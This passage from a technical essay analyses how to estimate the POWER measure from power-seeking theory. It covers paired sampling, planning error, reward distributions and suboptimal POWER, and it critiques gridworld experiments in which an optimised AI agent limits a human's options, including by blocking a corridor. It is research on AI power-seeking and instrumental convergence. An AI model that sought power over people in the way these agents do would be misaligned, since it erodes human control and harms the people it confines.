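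The advantage of paired sampling grows with γ. If the true gap is a fraction f of the largest possible gap, paired sampling needs about 7.4/f² reward functions, whatever the discount rate. At γ = 0.999, a gap of half the maximum is 0.0005, which requires 30 paired draws, compared with nearly 15 million independent draws per state. A gap of one tenth of the maximum requires about 740 paired draws.

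A 220-cell grid where every move can be undone has fewer than 440 pairs of neighbours. By the union bound, about 80 shared reward functions are enough at γ = 0.99 to rank every pair whose POWER differs by at least 0.005. Estimating every cell's POWER to within 0.01 still requires 45,400 by the earlier bound. So a sample much too small to give accurate values can still show which neighbour has more POWER.

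Sharing reward functions also helps with states farther apart. If an agent can travel between two states in d steps in either direction, then by the same argument each paired difference is at most 1 − γᵈ. For ten steps at γ = 0.99, this bound is about 0.096, and detecting a gap of 0.005 takes about 2,700 reward functions.

Value iteration produces paired results automatically, but giving each cell of a map its own error bar discards the pairing. Two neighbours may then appear indistinguishable because their bars overlap, even when nearly every sampled goal favours the same cell. Researchers should instead calculate the error bar from the difference between the two cells' values under each goal.

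### When pairing helps

The general technique is called common random numbers. Its effect on the variance of an estimated difference follows from a formula in Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*:

paired variance = independent variance − (2/n) × covariance

The covariance is positive when goals that give one state a high value also tend to give the other a high value. Subtracting one value from the other then cancels the variation they share.

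Sharma tested the technique in a simulated economy with 100 households, comparing learned government policies with and without a universal basic income. When the government was trained to balance output and equality, the estimated effect of the basic income on the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, was −0.039. Pairing the runs by their 22 shared random seeds gave a 95% confidence interval from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which was too wide to show whether inequality had fallen.

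Pairing can also make an estimate worse if the covariance is negative. The covariance can't be negative for POWER with IID rewards, because raising one state's reward never lowers Xᵢ at any state. It can be zero, as it is between the two rooms of the eight-state environment, which have no future states in common. With other reward distributions, the covariance can be negative. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two dead ends has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0. For two states that each lead to a different dead end, pairing doubles the variance of the estimated difference.

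Comparing two versions of an environment requires more care. Suppose a researcher adds a room to a grid to see how this changes POWER elsewhere. If the program reads rewards in order from one random sequence, the new cells use up some of the numbers, and later cells receive different rewards than before. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same problem in disease simulations, where a vaccine changes who gets infected and unrelated events then receive different random numbers too. For POWER, tying each random reward to the identity of its cell solves the problem, because old cells keep their rewards when new ones are added.

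The penalty in attainable utility preservation also uses paired values. For each auxiliary goal, it compares the optimal value after an action with the value after doing nothing, then averages the absolute differences across goals. An action that raises optimal value for half the goals and lowers it equally for the other half may leave the average optimal value unchanged, but it still receives a penalty.

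### Planning error does not average out

All these sample sizes assume that the planner finds the true optimal value for every goal. If it doesn't, the estimate has another source of error:

estimate − POWER = planning error + sampling error

Planning error is the average difference between the computed and exact values of Xᵢ for the sampled goals. Sampling error is the difference between the average exact Xᵢ and POWER. Sampling more goals shrinks the sampling error towards zero, but the planning error converges to its average over the goal distribution, which may not be zero.

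Stopping value iteration early can underestimate optimal value. In an example from *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, one state's true value is 1/(1 − γ), but its computed value after k sweeps is (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). The same shortfall occurs at the shutdown state when its reward is 1, so at γ = 0.99, 100 sweeps recover only 63% of the reward that counts towards POWER.

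With uniform rewards, the estimated POWER of shutdown would then approach 0.315 as the sample grew, although the correct value is 0.5. After a million sampled reward functions, the estimate would almost certainly be within 0.002 of 0.315. Its confidence interval would be very narrow and would exclude 0.5.

When value iteration is feasible, the planning error should usually be much smaller than the sampling error. For example, if the total error must stay below 0.01 at γ = 0.99, splitting it equally between sampling and planning takes about 73,800 goals with 527 sweeps each, or 39 million sweeps. Allowing 0.009 for sampling and 0.001 for planning takes about 22,800 goals with 687 sweeps each, or 16 million sweeps. The second split needs fewer sweeps because reducing the planning error by a factor of ten takes only about 230 more sweeps per goal, while the same reduction in sampling error takes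 100 times as many goals.

In a small environment, policy iteration can remove the planning error, apart from rounding. It repeatedly calculates a policy's value and improves the policy until no further improvement is possible. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, it takes fewer iterations than value iteration in practice, but the computation per iteration can be prohibitive because it includes a term that grows with the cube of the number of states. That term is about 11 million for 220 states and 10¹⁸ for a million.

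Pairing does not reliably remove planning error either. In Turner's earlier example, one state offers an immediate choice between two final states, while another makes the agent wait a step before choosing among three. At γ = 0.99, the first state's POWER is 0.667 and the second's is 0.748. After only three sweeps of value iteration, the expected estimates are 0.0133 and 0.0124, so the first state appears to have more POWER, and sampling more reward functions would make a researcher more confident in this wrong order.

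## What have the gridworld experiments measured?

The gridworld experiments have measured an agent's POWER at each position on grids of up to 220 cells, and how the POWER of two agents is related when they share a smaller grid. They have not measured how often agents move towards high-POWER positions.

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, began a three-part series of experiments on POWER. He knew of no earlier experiments on it. Gladstone AI later released the software as POWERplay, which estimates POWER in single-agent MDPs and certain two-agent settings. Gladstone AI says the tool can reproduce every figure in the series, and that a graduate student with some Python experience should be able to start reproducing them within an hour.

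The program uses the standard estimator, with uniform IID rewards and value iteration as the planner, and colours each grid cell by its estimated POWER. Harris does not say how many reward functions each map is based on, so readers can't tell how much sampling error the printed values contain.

### One agent in a maze

On a 3×3 grid, where the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, Harris found that POWER was highest in the centre. The centre has more neighbours than a corner and is at most two steps from any cell, while opposite corners are four steps apart.

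Harris then used a maze with 31 open cells on a 7×7 grid. With γ = 0.01, almost all the weight is on the next step, so POWER depends on how many cells the agent can occupy next. With n choices, the best uniform reward averages n/(n + 1):

| Position in the maze | Choices, including staying put | Approximate POWER at γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 0.67 |
| Corridor | 3 | 0.75 |
| Three-way junction | 4 | 0.80 |

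These values are accurate to within 0.01, because the steps after the next one have a total weight of only 0.01. They match the pattern Harris reports, in which cells of the same type (junction, corridor or dead end) had about the same POWER wherever they were in the maze.

For a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), a junction's location also affects POWER, which was highest in a small group of cells around the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of choices. One is at least ten steps from the bottom right of the maze, while the other is near the middle and at most seven steps from any cell.

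The reason is travel time. A far-sighted agent usually heads for one of the best cells in the maze and stays there. With IID rewards, every cell is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does better when it starts at a short average distance from the other cells. Each extra step on the way replaces one step at the best reward, which averages 31/32, with one at the reward of an ordinary cell, which averages a little under 1/2. At γ = 0.99, a single step has a weight of about 0.01, so one more step of average distance lowers POWER by roughly 0.005. The loss is smaller when the agent can stay at a nearby cell that is almost as good.

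Harris saw the same change on a 220-cell grid shaped like a robot's face. The map mostly reflected local features for a short-sighted agent and distances across the whole grid at γ = 0.99.

### How much more POWER the centre has

Harris describes POWER as becoming "more concentrated" as γ rises, and suggests that far-sighted agents might therefore compete for a few valuable positions. The pattern is real, but the differences in POWER between positions are small. In the animated version of the maze map, the colour scale runs from the lowest to the highest value in each frame, so a small difference can look the same as a large one.

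The central junction is at most seven steps from any other cell, so the limit on differences between nearby states implies that, at γ = 0.99, its POWER can exceed that of the most remote dead end by at most 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 0.07. At γ = 0.01, a junction's POWER exceeds a dead end's by about 0.13. As γ approaches 1, the differences shrink to zero and every cell's POWER approaches 31/32, because a few steps of travel no longer matter.

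Far-sightedness therefore changes which cells rank highest, but it doesn't make the top cells much better than the rest. An agent that starts in the wrong part of this maze can walk to the middle, because every move can be undone.

Harris also writes that a state's POWER always increases with γ. This holds on these grids because the agent can stay in any cell, so it never has to give up a good reward once it has found one. It does not hold in general. In the left-hand room, for example, the low state's POWER fell as γ increased.

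### Adding a second agent

The later experiments put two simulated agents on the same grid, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, had already extended ideas about power to settings with several agents. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, describe a procedure that works on grids:

1. Draw one reward function for the human and one for the AI.
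2. Find the human's optimal policy while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze the human's policy and find the AI's optimal policy against it.
4. Calculate the value each agent gets when both follow these policies, and apply POWER's two corrections.
5. Repeat with new pairs of reward functions and average the results for each agent.

The order reflects an assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would hardly change while it learned. It also avoids having both agents adapt to each other, which could lead to several stable outcomes and make POWER depend on which one the researcher chose.

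The two agents' scores therefore measure different things. The AI's policy is optimal in the environment where the researchers evaluate it, but the human's policy was optimal only while the AI moved at random. The human's POWER is the average value of an outdated policy, so it can be lower than what the human could achieve by adapting. We can learn little from this setup about evenly matched opponents, such as two chess players of equal strength.

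A state must now include both agents' positions. On a 3×3 grid, each agent can be in any of nine cells, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each joint state has one POWER value for the human and one for the AI.

### Identical and independent goals

The researchers summarised each experiment with the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's across all joint states. A correlation of 1 means that the human's POWER rises linearly with the AI's, and a negative correlation means that states with more POWER for one agent tend to have less for the other.

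When both agents always had the same reward function, the correlation on the 3×3 grid was exactly 1. This follows from the definition, because agents that receive the same reward at every step have the same POWER in every state. The human's POWER was 0.914 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and 0.921 with the positions reversed. The AI planned around the human's actual policy, while the human planned around an AI that moved at random, so the AI could make better use of the central position for both agents.

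When the two reward functions were independent, the correlation was about −0.5. The human still had the most POWER in the centre, but now did better when the AI was in a corner. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", meaning that agents with unrelated goals tend to benefit from opposing situations.

The researchers also mixed the two cases by giving the agents identical goals with some probability and independent goals otherwise. The correlation between their POWERs reached zero when that probability was about 0.2. This threshold depends on how the goals were mixed, so it is not a general estimate of how closely an AI's goals must match a person's.

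### Why the correlation is negative

The result is surprising because these agents could pass through each other and could not use anything up. The negative correlation comes largely from how the experiment assigns rewards.

Each agent receives an independent random reward for every *joint* state. The human's reward for standing in a particular cell therefore changes completely when the AI moves, even if the AI is on the other side of the grid.

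Suppose the human can step into either of two cells and cares only about the next step. If the AI can't move, the human picks the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. If the AI can also step into either of two cells, each human move leads to one of two joint states with equal probability, so the move is worth the average of their random rewards. These averages tend to lie closer to 1/2 than single rewards do, so the human gains less by choosing between them. The better of the two is worth 37/60 on average, or about 0.62.

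The human would have had the same POWER if the AI had kept moving at random instead of optimising. The AI's goal is unrelated to the human's, so each of its two moves is equally likely whatever the human's goal is. The AI is better off because it knows the human's frozen policy, so it can predict the human's next cell, pick the better of two rewards and get 2/3.

More choices for the AI therefore raise its own POWER and lower the human's, even without any competition. The one-step calculation also comes close to the values from the maze. At γ = 0.1, the human's POWER in one position was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when it was at a junction. For a human with four choices, the calculation gives about 0.67 and 0.65. It explains, too, why the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was.

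The effect would disappear if each agent's rewards depended only on its own position and the agents could still pass through each other. The AI's position would then not affect the human's POWER, so the correlation across all joint states would be exactly zero at every discount rate.

Harris presents the series as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. The results without physical interaction are weak evidence for it, because they depend on the human having arbitrary preferences about the AI's exact location. People do care about what others do, but the value they place on each destination rarely changes arbitrarily with every step someone else takes.

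### When the agents can block each other

Harris and simonsdsuo then repeated the maze experiment but did not let the agents occupy the same cell. This removed the 31 joint states in which they overlap, leaving 31 × 30 = 930 of the original 961. The agents' goals were independent throughout.

| Discount rate | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they cannot |
|---|---|---|
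| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the rule made the correlation less negative. Adjacent agents now get in each other's way, which lowers POWER for both and offsets part of the negative relationship. The rule also reversed the earlier comparison. The human's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640 in the state with the AI in a corridor, where the agents were side by side, but only from 0.653 to 0.651 in the state with the AI at the junction.

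For far-sighted agents, the rule made the correlation more negative, and the maps show why. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right. When the human was inside it and the AI was close enough to block the exit, the human had unusually little POWER and the AI had more than it had anywhere else. This held in one example where the AI was still two steps from the blocking position.

This is better evidence of conflict than the earlier correlations, because the AI can now physically limit what the human does. But the result still depends on the AI's goals, which assign a value to the human's position. Trapping the human probably helps the AI by keeping the pair in joint states that happen to give it a high reward. An AI whose goals depended only on its own position would gain nothing from trapping someone who wasn't in its way.

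Blocking the corridor also restricts the AI's own movement, since it has to stand at the mouth. In a reply to a reader, Harris pointed out that the AI in this example had more POWER when it kept its own options open than when it actually confined the human. Its POWER rose because it could block the corridor if a particular goal required it.

The researchers noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they did not publish the data. If the same thing happens elsewhere, a map made at a moderate discount rate could miss a conflict that matters to a more far-sighted agent.

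The correlation also doesn't capture some of these differences. It was −0.45 for both kinds of agent under the no-overlap rule, but a few states around one corridor strongly influenced the far-sighted result. A correlation also doesn't measure how large the differences in POWER are, since doubling them all would leave it unchanged.

### What a second agent costs

Adding a second agent squares the number of states when the agents can share cells. The 220-cell grid would have 48,400 joint states with two agents and 10.6 million with three. A million-cell grid would have a trillion joint states with two agents.

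Planning takes even more computation than one would expect from these numbers. With five actions per agent, each update of the human's policy has to average over up to five random moves by the AI. One sweep on the 220-cell grid takes up to 1.2 million calculations, compared with 1,100 for a single agent. Planning for the AI takes fewer, 242,000 per sweep, because the human's frozen policy makes the next state predictable.

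With 460 sweeps for each agent, one pair of goals takes up to about 670 million calculations. At a billion calculations per second, a thousand pairs would take about 11 minutes, while a thousand goals for a single agent would take half a second. The two-agent computation is still feasible, but the two-agent experiments that Harris and simonsdsuo report are much smaller, with at most 961 joint states.

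### High POWER does not mean that most agents go there

A map of POWER can show which actions are power-seeking. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. But an action can seek more POWER and still be the wrong choice for most goals.

Their Proposition B.1 proves this with a counterexample. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions.

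A one-way corridor with three cells produces the same numbers. The agent chooses whether to enter at the first cell or the middle one, and in any cell it can stay or move forward. Rewards are uniform and IID, and the agent is very far-sighted (γ is close to 1).

From the first cell, the agent can eventually settle in the best of three cells, which gives POWER 3/4. From the middle cell, it can settle only in the better of two, which gives POWER 2/3. But entering at the first cell is worthwhile only if that cell has the highest reward, which happens for 1/3 of goals. For the other 2/3, the agent ends up in the middle or last cell anyway, and it gets there a step sooner by entering at the middle.

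The first cell has more POWER because POWER depends on how much an agent gains as well as how often. When the first cell is the best, being able to stay there raises the agent's reward by 1/4 per step on average. For the remaining goals, starting there delays the agent by only one step, and the effect of that delay disappears as γ approaches 1.

The published maps measure how much POWER each position offers. They don't count how many goals make it optimal to go there, so they can't establish on their own that most agents would go to high-POWER positions. This distinction matters when people cite the experiments. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, lists POWERplay among the evidence that power-seeking "has now been formalized and, at gridworld scale, measured".

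With little extra work, researchers could measure how often the optimal action leads to more POWER. Value iteration already finds the best action in every state for each sampled reward function. Recording those actions would give the share of reward functions for which each action is optimal, and researchers could then compare these shares with the map of POWER.

In a reply to a reader, Harris suggested a related experiment that would let agents pursue their goals and plot their POWER at each state they visit. Harris expected POWER to rise at first, as agents move to junctions that are useful for many goals, and then fall as they commit to one goal. An agent heading for a reward at a dead end would have less POWER on arrival than it had on the way.

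Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and their series covers only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. All the published maps use uniform IID rewards, which they say are less sparse than real-world rewards. In early tests, the results also depended fairly strongly on how the AI moved while the human was learning. When the AI followed a fixed policy instead of moving at random, the human tended to be more vulnerable to the optimised AI later.

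## Which reward functions should be sampled when the states cannot be listed?

When an environment has too many states to list, the most sensible reward functions to sample are those that depend on a limited set of features or reward completing tasks from a list. The gridworld experiments used an independent reward for every state, but this works badly in very large environments. With uniform rewards, nearly every state with many options scores close to 1, and irrelevant details can greatly change the score. Features and tasks avoid these problems, but someone has to choose them, and POWER depends on the choice.

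### How much the reward distribution matters

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* illustrates this with an extreme case. Suppose the distribution always returns the same reward function, which gives 1 to the shutdown state in the eight-state environment and 0 to every other state. Shutdown then has POWER 1, the highest possible value. Every state in the two rooms has POWER 0, because the agent can't reach shutdown from either room.

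In response, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* compares states across all permutations of a distribution. A permutation keeps the same rewards but changes which states receive them. Here there are eight distinct results, one for each state that could receive the reward of 1. Shutdown has more POWER than the low state on the right in one of them, when shutdown has the reward. The low state on the right has more in two, when the reward is in low or high on the right. Both have POWER 0 in the other five. The low state on the right therefore has more POWER in twice as many cases as shutdown does.

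The paper proves that, for any bounded reward distribution, one state has at least as much POWER as another under at least half of the distribution's permutations if the first state's options include a relabelled copy of the second's. This can be useful in large environments because comparing states this way requires no planning. In Pac-Man, for example, a dead player stays in a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. A very far-sighted agent therefore has at least as much POWER alive as dead under at least half of the permutations.

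However, the vote doesn't produce a numerical estimate, because it leaves out the size of each difference. With one rewarded state, the low states on the left and right tie at two votes each. But averaged over all eight positions of the reward at γ = 0.5, the right has POWER 0.25 and the left 0.21, because an agent on the left can visit high only every other step. The theorem also doesn't rank two states if neither has a copy of the other's options. It counts every permutation equally, although the paper acknowledges that people may be more likely to specify some than others.

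If rewards are IID, permuting their distribution leaves it unchanged, so there is only one distribution to consider, and any ranking that follows from the theorem holds outright. IID rewards therefore look like a neutral choice, and they do give a numerical estimate of power.

### Independent rewards with many outcomes

Suppose an agent is one step from N permanent outcomes and can choose any of them. With uniform IID rewards, its POWER is N/(N + 1), the average of the largest of N draws. With Gaussian rewards (mean 0, standard deviation 1), this average grows without limit, roughly as √(2 ln N).

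| Permanent outcomes | POWER, uniform rewards | POWER, Gaussian rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.54 |
| 1 million | 0.9999990 | 4.86 |
| 2 million | 0.9999995 | 5.00 |

The 2021 definition of POWER covers only bounded rewards, so it excludes Gaussian ones, but the average optimal value under Gaussian rewards is still finite if the number of outcomes is finite.

Under uniform rewards, doubling the number of outcomes from one million to two million raises POWER by only about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Planning error is a bigger obstacle to detecting this increase than sampling error. A planning error of even one in a million could hide it, but with an exact planner, a few dozen sampled reward functions would be enough, because the best of a million uniform rewards hardly varies from one draw to the next.

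At this scale, the shape of the distribution also matters much more to the earlier comparison between choosing now and waiting a step for more options. Suppose one state offers a million outcomes immediately and another offers two million after a forced step. Waiting gives more POWER only if γ exceeds about 0.999999 with uniform rewards, but about 0.97 with Gaussian rewards. At γ = 0.99, the two distributions rank the states differently, and the environment doesn't determine which ranking is right.

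### When irrelevant details count as goals

When rewards are IID across states, two states that differ in one trivial detail get unrelated rewards. Suppose an agent can choose among ten permanent outcomes, and the environment model also records the positions of 20 irrelevant light switches. Each outcome then has 2²⁰ versions, or about a million, each with its own random reward.

If the agent can set the switches as it likes, it has over ten million outcomes to choose from, and its POWER rises from 0.909 to 0.9999999. If the switches end up in random positions, each of its ten choices is worth the average of about a million random rewards. These averages are all very close to 1/2, so its POWER falls to about 0.5004. (The same averaging lowered the human's POWER in the two-agent gridworlds.)

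Independent rewards also make planning harder. The reward in one state gives no information about the reward in a similar state, so a planner must check all ten million outcomes to guarantee that it has found the best one. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) faced this problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* when they applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life that has billions of states. They concluded that learning values for uniformly random rewards would take an extreme amount of experience.

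### Three alternatives

| Sampled rewards | What becomes easier to compute | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of features | Values depend on feature totals, so the reward has few dimensions | Which features count, and how to draw their weights |
| Reaching one goal state | If actions have certain effects, values depend only on distances | How finely to divide the world into states |
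| Completing a task from a list | Each value is a discounted chance of success, and a short list needs no sampling | Which tasks to list, and how much each counts |

### Rewards built from features

A feature-based reward function has the form

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

where each φ measures a feature of the state and each w is a randomly drawn weight. To find a policy's value, a planner only needs the discounted total of each feature along the way. With ten features, the reward has only ten dimensions, even if there are 2⁵⁰ states, and Regan and Boutilier's results suggest that this keeps down the number of nondominated policies. The planner still has to predict how the environment will change, so feature-based rewards do not make every large environment solvable.

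If the features leave out the light switches, all versions of an outcome get the same reward. POWER then returns to 0.909, whether the agent or chance sets the switches.

Basing reward on features can also strengthen the permutation results. In an example by Turner, an agent can go left, where there are two final states, or right, where there are three. If every state can have its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the permutations of any reward function favour going right. Suppose instead that reward depends only on the shape marked on the agent's cell, with a triangle available on the left and a circle and a star on the right. Three different positive weights can be assigned to these shapes in six ways. The largest weight falls on the circle or the star in four of them, so the guaranteed share favouring right rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

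Other features can have the opposite effect. Suppose a living agent can either die or choose among 1,000 permanent ways of staying alive. With uniform IID rewards for every outcome, its POWER is 0.999. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", and their weights are independent and uniform, its POWER is 2/3 and half of all goals favour dying.

The signs of the weights also affect POWER. In another of Turner's examples, the features are the agent's coordinates, and the agent can end up at (−1, −1) or (1, 1). If both weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is −1 at (−1, −1) and 1 at (1, 1). If they are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, POWER is 0 at both positions.

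In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained a neural network to compress the agent's view into a single number and used that number as the reward, so they didn't have to choose features by hand. On one task, an agent trained to preserve its ability to pursue this reward caused 39% of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused and earned 11% more reward for the task itself. When they compressed the view into more numbers and weighted them randomly, the resulting rewards were harder to learn.

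These results show that a learned feature can supply a usable reward in a very large environment. The experiment measured side effects, so it didn't test whether such a reward gives accurate POWER estimates. The method also chooses features implicitly, because the network learned them from 100,000 steps of random exploration, and the average leaves out any goal that the network's representation can't express.

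### Rewards for reaching one state

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) drew one goal state uniformly from all states and gave a reward of 1 for reaching it. They wanted an agent to avoid side effects by keeping possible future tasks achievable. If the best policy takes N steps to reach the goal, the optimal value is γᴺ, or the average of γᴺ if N is random.

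If the agent can stay at its goal and collect the reward at every step, POWER's corrections change this to γᴺ⁻¹ for any goal at least one step away, and to 1 if the agent is already there. We can then calculate POWER by counting steps. On a 3×3 grid at γ = 0.9, the centre has five cells within one step, including itself, and four cells two steps away, so its POWER is (5 + 4 × 0.9)/9, or about 0.96. A corner has POWER 0.89. On larger deterministic maps, a single search outward from a state gives its distance to every goal, so sampling is unnecessary.

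Krakovna and colleagues expected these simple goals to cover more complex ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also perform a task that involves both. But an agent that can achieve each of two goals separately can't always achieve them together. Suppose one agent has enough fuel for one trip and another has enough for two trips. They may be able to reach either of two towns equally quickly. If each goal is to reach one town, the agents get the same score, although only the second can visit both towns.

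Sampling goal states uniformly also fails when the agent can't reach most states. Suppose an environment has 2⁵⁰ states and the agent can reach a million of them. Only about one random goal in a billion is reachable, so a sample of 18,400 goals would almost certainly give every state an estimate of 0. These estimates satisfy the error limit of 0.01 but are useless for comparing states.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) rejected single-state goals as too specific for complex environments. They also warned that such goals give misleading results when someone refines the model. For example, an agent that can reach three of ten outcomes can achieve 30% of the goals. Splitting one of the unreachable outcomes into 1,000 versions cuts this to 0.3%, although the agent can still do everything it could before.

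### Tasks from a list

Heitzig and Potham instead define a goal as a *set* of states. For example, the goal "the room is lit" includes every state in which the room is lit, whatever else is true. If the reward comes once, on completion, the value of a goal is the discounted probability of achieving it. An exact average over 500 goals requires solving 500 planning problems. If there are many more goals, the earlier sampling bound still applies, so about 18,400 randomly chosen goals are enough to estimate the average at one state.

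*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) requires the list of goals to cover every state with at least one goal. Its measure raises a person's ability to achieve each goal to a power ζ, adds up the results, and takes the logarithm to base 2. All goals count equally, and adding an unreachable goal doesn't change the measure. If the measure used an average instead of a sum, adding a goal that is unreachable from every state would lower every average in the same proportion, so the ranking would stay the same.

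The exponent corrects a weakness of averaging success rates. Suppose a person can choose between two certain outcomes, or between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is a goal, the average success rate is 1/2 in both cases. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, the sum of the squared success rates is 2 for the certain outcomes and 1 for the coin tosses. Uniform IID rewards also give the certain outcomes a higher score here.

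Even when every listed goal counts equally, the list favours activities that it divides into more goals. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the sum can be read as assuming that each goal on the list is equally likely. Replacing "make a hot drink" with "make tea", "make coffee" and "make cocoa" therefore triples the weight given to making hot drinks. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving goals from what language models have learned about people in general, without predicting what any individual wants. This might produce a more sensible list than a uniform draw over states, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide the goals and how to weight them.

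### Does the distribution have to match what agents want?

Thorstad argues that the permutation results are little help in predicting how a real agent will behave, because an agent acts on its own values and not on permutations of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those values can be swapped mathematically, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it barely changes the chance that this person will commit a crime.

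A reward distribution that treats all states alike is not a forecast of what agents will want, because a forecast would need evidence about how agents learn and how people train them. This objection matters less when POWER only measures capability, since a person can have the power to do something they would never want to do. Even then, the researcher has to explain why the sampled goals are the relevant ones.

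Tarsney defends a more limited use of random goals, as a way to represent ignorance and not as a claim that real agents' goals are random. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Some conclusions hold for every distribution that meets these conditions. For example, if one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it.

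Tarsney also proves that these conditions can't rank every pair of positions. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and faces equal chances of the other nine. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, while the others have 1/12 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one values the first position at 1 and the second at 0.92, while an agent that likes only one outcome values them at 0.11 and 0.25. Averaged over uniform IID rewards, the second position scores higher, 0.57 to 0.55, but that ranking depends on the choice of distribution.

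A researcher can check for this by sampling both goals that almost any outcome satisfies and goals that very few outcomes satisfy. If the ranking changes, a well-motivated distribution is needed to support it. The choice of distribution matters least when one position gives the agent nearly absolute power, meaning that the agent can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney notes that such a position is close to the best possible for any goal.

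## What does an estimate mean when the planner is not optimal?

An estimate made with an imperfect planner measures how well that planner can achieve the sampled goals, which may be much worse than the best possible performance. If a researcher runs the planner's policies and measures the rewards they collect, the result is a lower bound on POWER, apart from sampling error. If the researcher uses values predicted by a learning algorithm, the result can be too high or too low, and the errors can change which of two states ranks higher.

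### The lottery problem

Optimal value includes reward that an agent doesn't know how to get. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* uses the example of a lottery. Suppose a shop sells a million scratch cards and only one wins. If card number 527,301 is the winner, then "take card number 527,301" is the optimal policy for anyone who wants the prize. POWER is therefore calculated as if every customer could win at will, although a customer who can't tell the cards apart has one chance in a million.

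The difficulty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge rather than from chance. If the shop drew the winning number after the sale, no policy could win more than one time in a million, and optimal value would already reflect that. Passwords raise the same problem as scratch cards, because the right sequence of keystrokes exists even if the agent doesn't know it.

### Suboptimal POWER

The paper's solution is to replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. A function called pol takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy that this agent would follow. Suboptimal POWER is the average value of those policies, with POWER's usual corrections:

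suboptimal POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V_pol(s, R, γ) − R(s)]

Here V_pol(s, R, γ) is the discounted reward that the agent collects starting from s when it follows its own policy for R. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the formula gives ordinary POWER.

In the paper's example, an agent has 10^(10^10) actions, a number with about ten billion digits. From the starting state, half the actions lead to state A and half to state B. At A, half the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. At B, one action leads to outcome 3, another leads to outcome 4, and the rest lead to outcome 5. Each outcome is permanent. An agent that explores at random will soon find outcomes 1, 2 and 5 but almost certainly never find 3 or 4.

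With uniform IID rewards and γ = 1, only the final outcome matters:

| What the agent knows | Suboptimal POWER at the start | At A | At B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five outcomes | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that knows nothing does the same thing whatever its goal, so it gets the average reward. Once it can reach several outcomes, it picks the one with the highest reward.

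The ranking of A and B reverses as the agent learns. With partial knowledge, the agent can choose between two outcomes at A but can reach only outcome 5 from B, so A gives it more power. With full knowledge, it can choose among three outcomes at B and two at A, so B gives it more. Ordinary POWER ranks B higher from the beginning, which poorly describes the power of an agent that will never find the two rare actions.

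Suboptimal POWER therefore depends on both the agent and the state. An agent can gain it by moving to a better state or by learning. An agent's POWER can also be lower than the average reward, which is impossible for an optimal agent with IID rewards. Suppose an agent has confused two doors and always walks through the wrong one. It gets the smaller of two rewards, which averages 1/3, and would do better on average if someone locked either door.

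The definition treats the agent's knowledge as fixed. For each goal, pol returns one policy that depends only on the current state, so the definition does not count a discovery the agent is about to make unless the state records what the agent has learned.

In a large environment, every practical planner is a suboptimal policy. The estimate is most informative when the researcher's planner resembles the agent being studied. A weak planner can miss abilities that a stronger agent has, so a low estimate doesn't show that the stronger agent lacks power.

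### Two kinds of planning error

For any goal, the true value of an imperfect policy can't exceed the optimal value. This also holds on average over goals, so suboptimal POWER is never higher than POWER. A researcher can estimate suboptimal POWER without bias by running each policy many times and averaging the discounted rewards.

Lower bounds on POWER aren't enough to rank two states without some idea of how far each bound is below the true value. Two states with estimates of 0.60 and 0.55 might have true POWERs of 0.62 and 0.80, because the planner may be much further from optimal when it starts from the second state.

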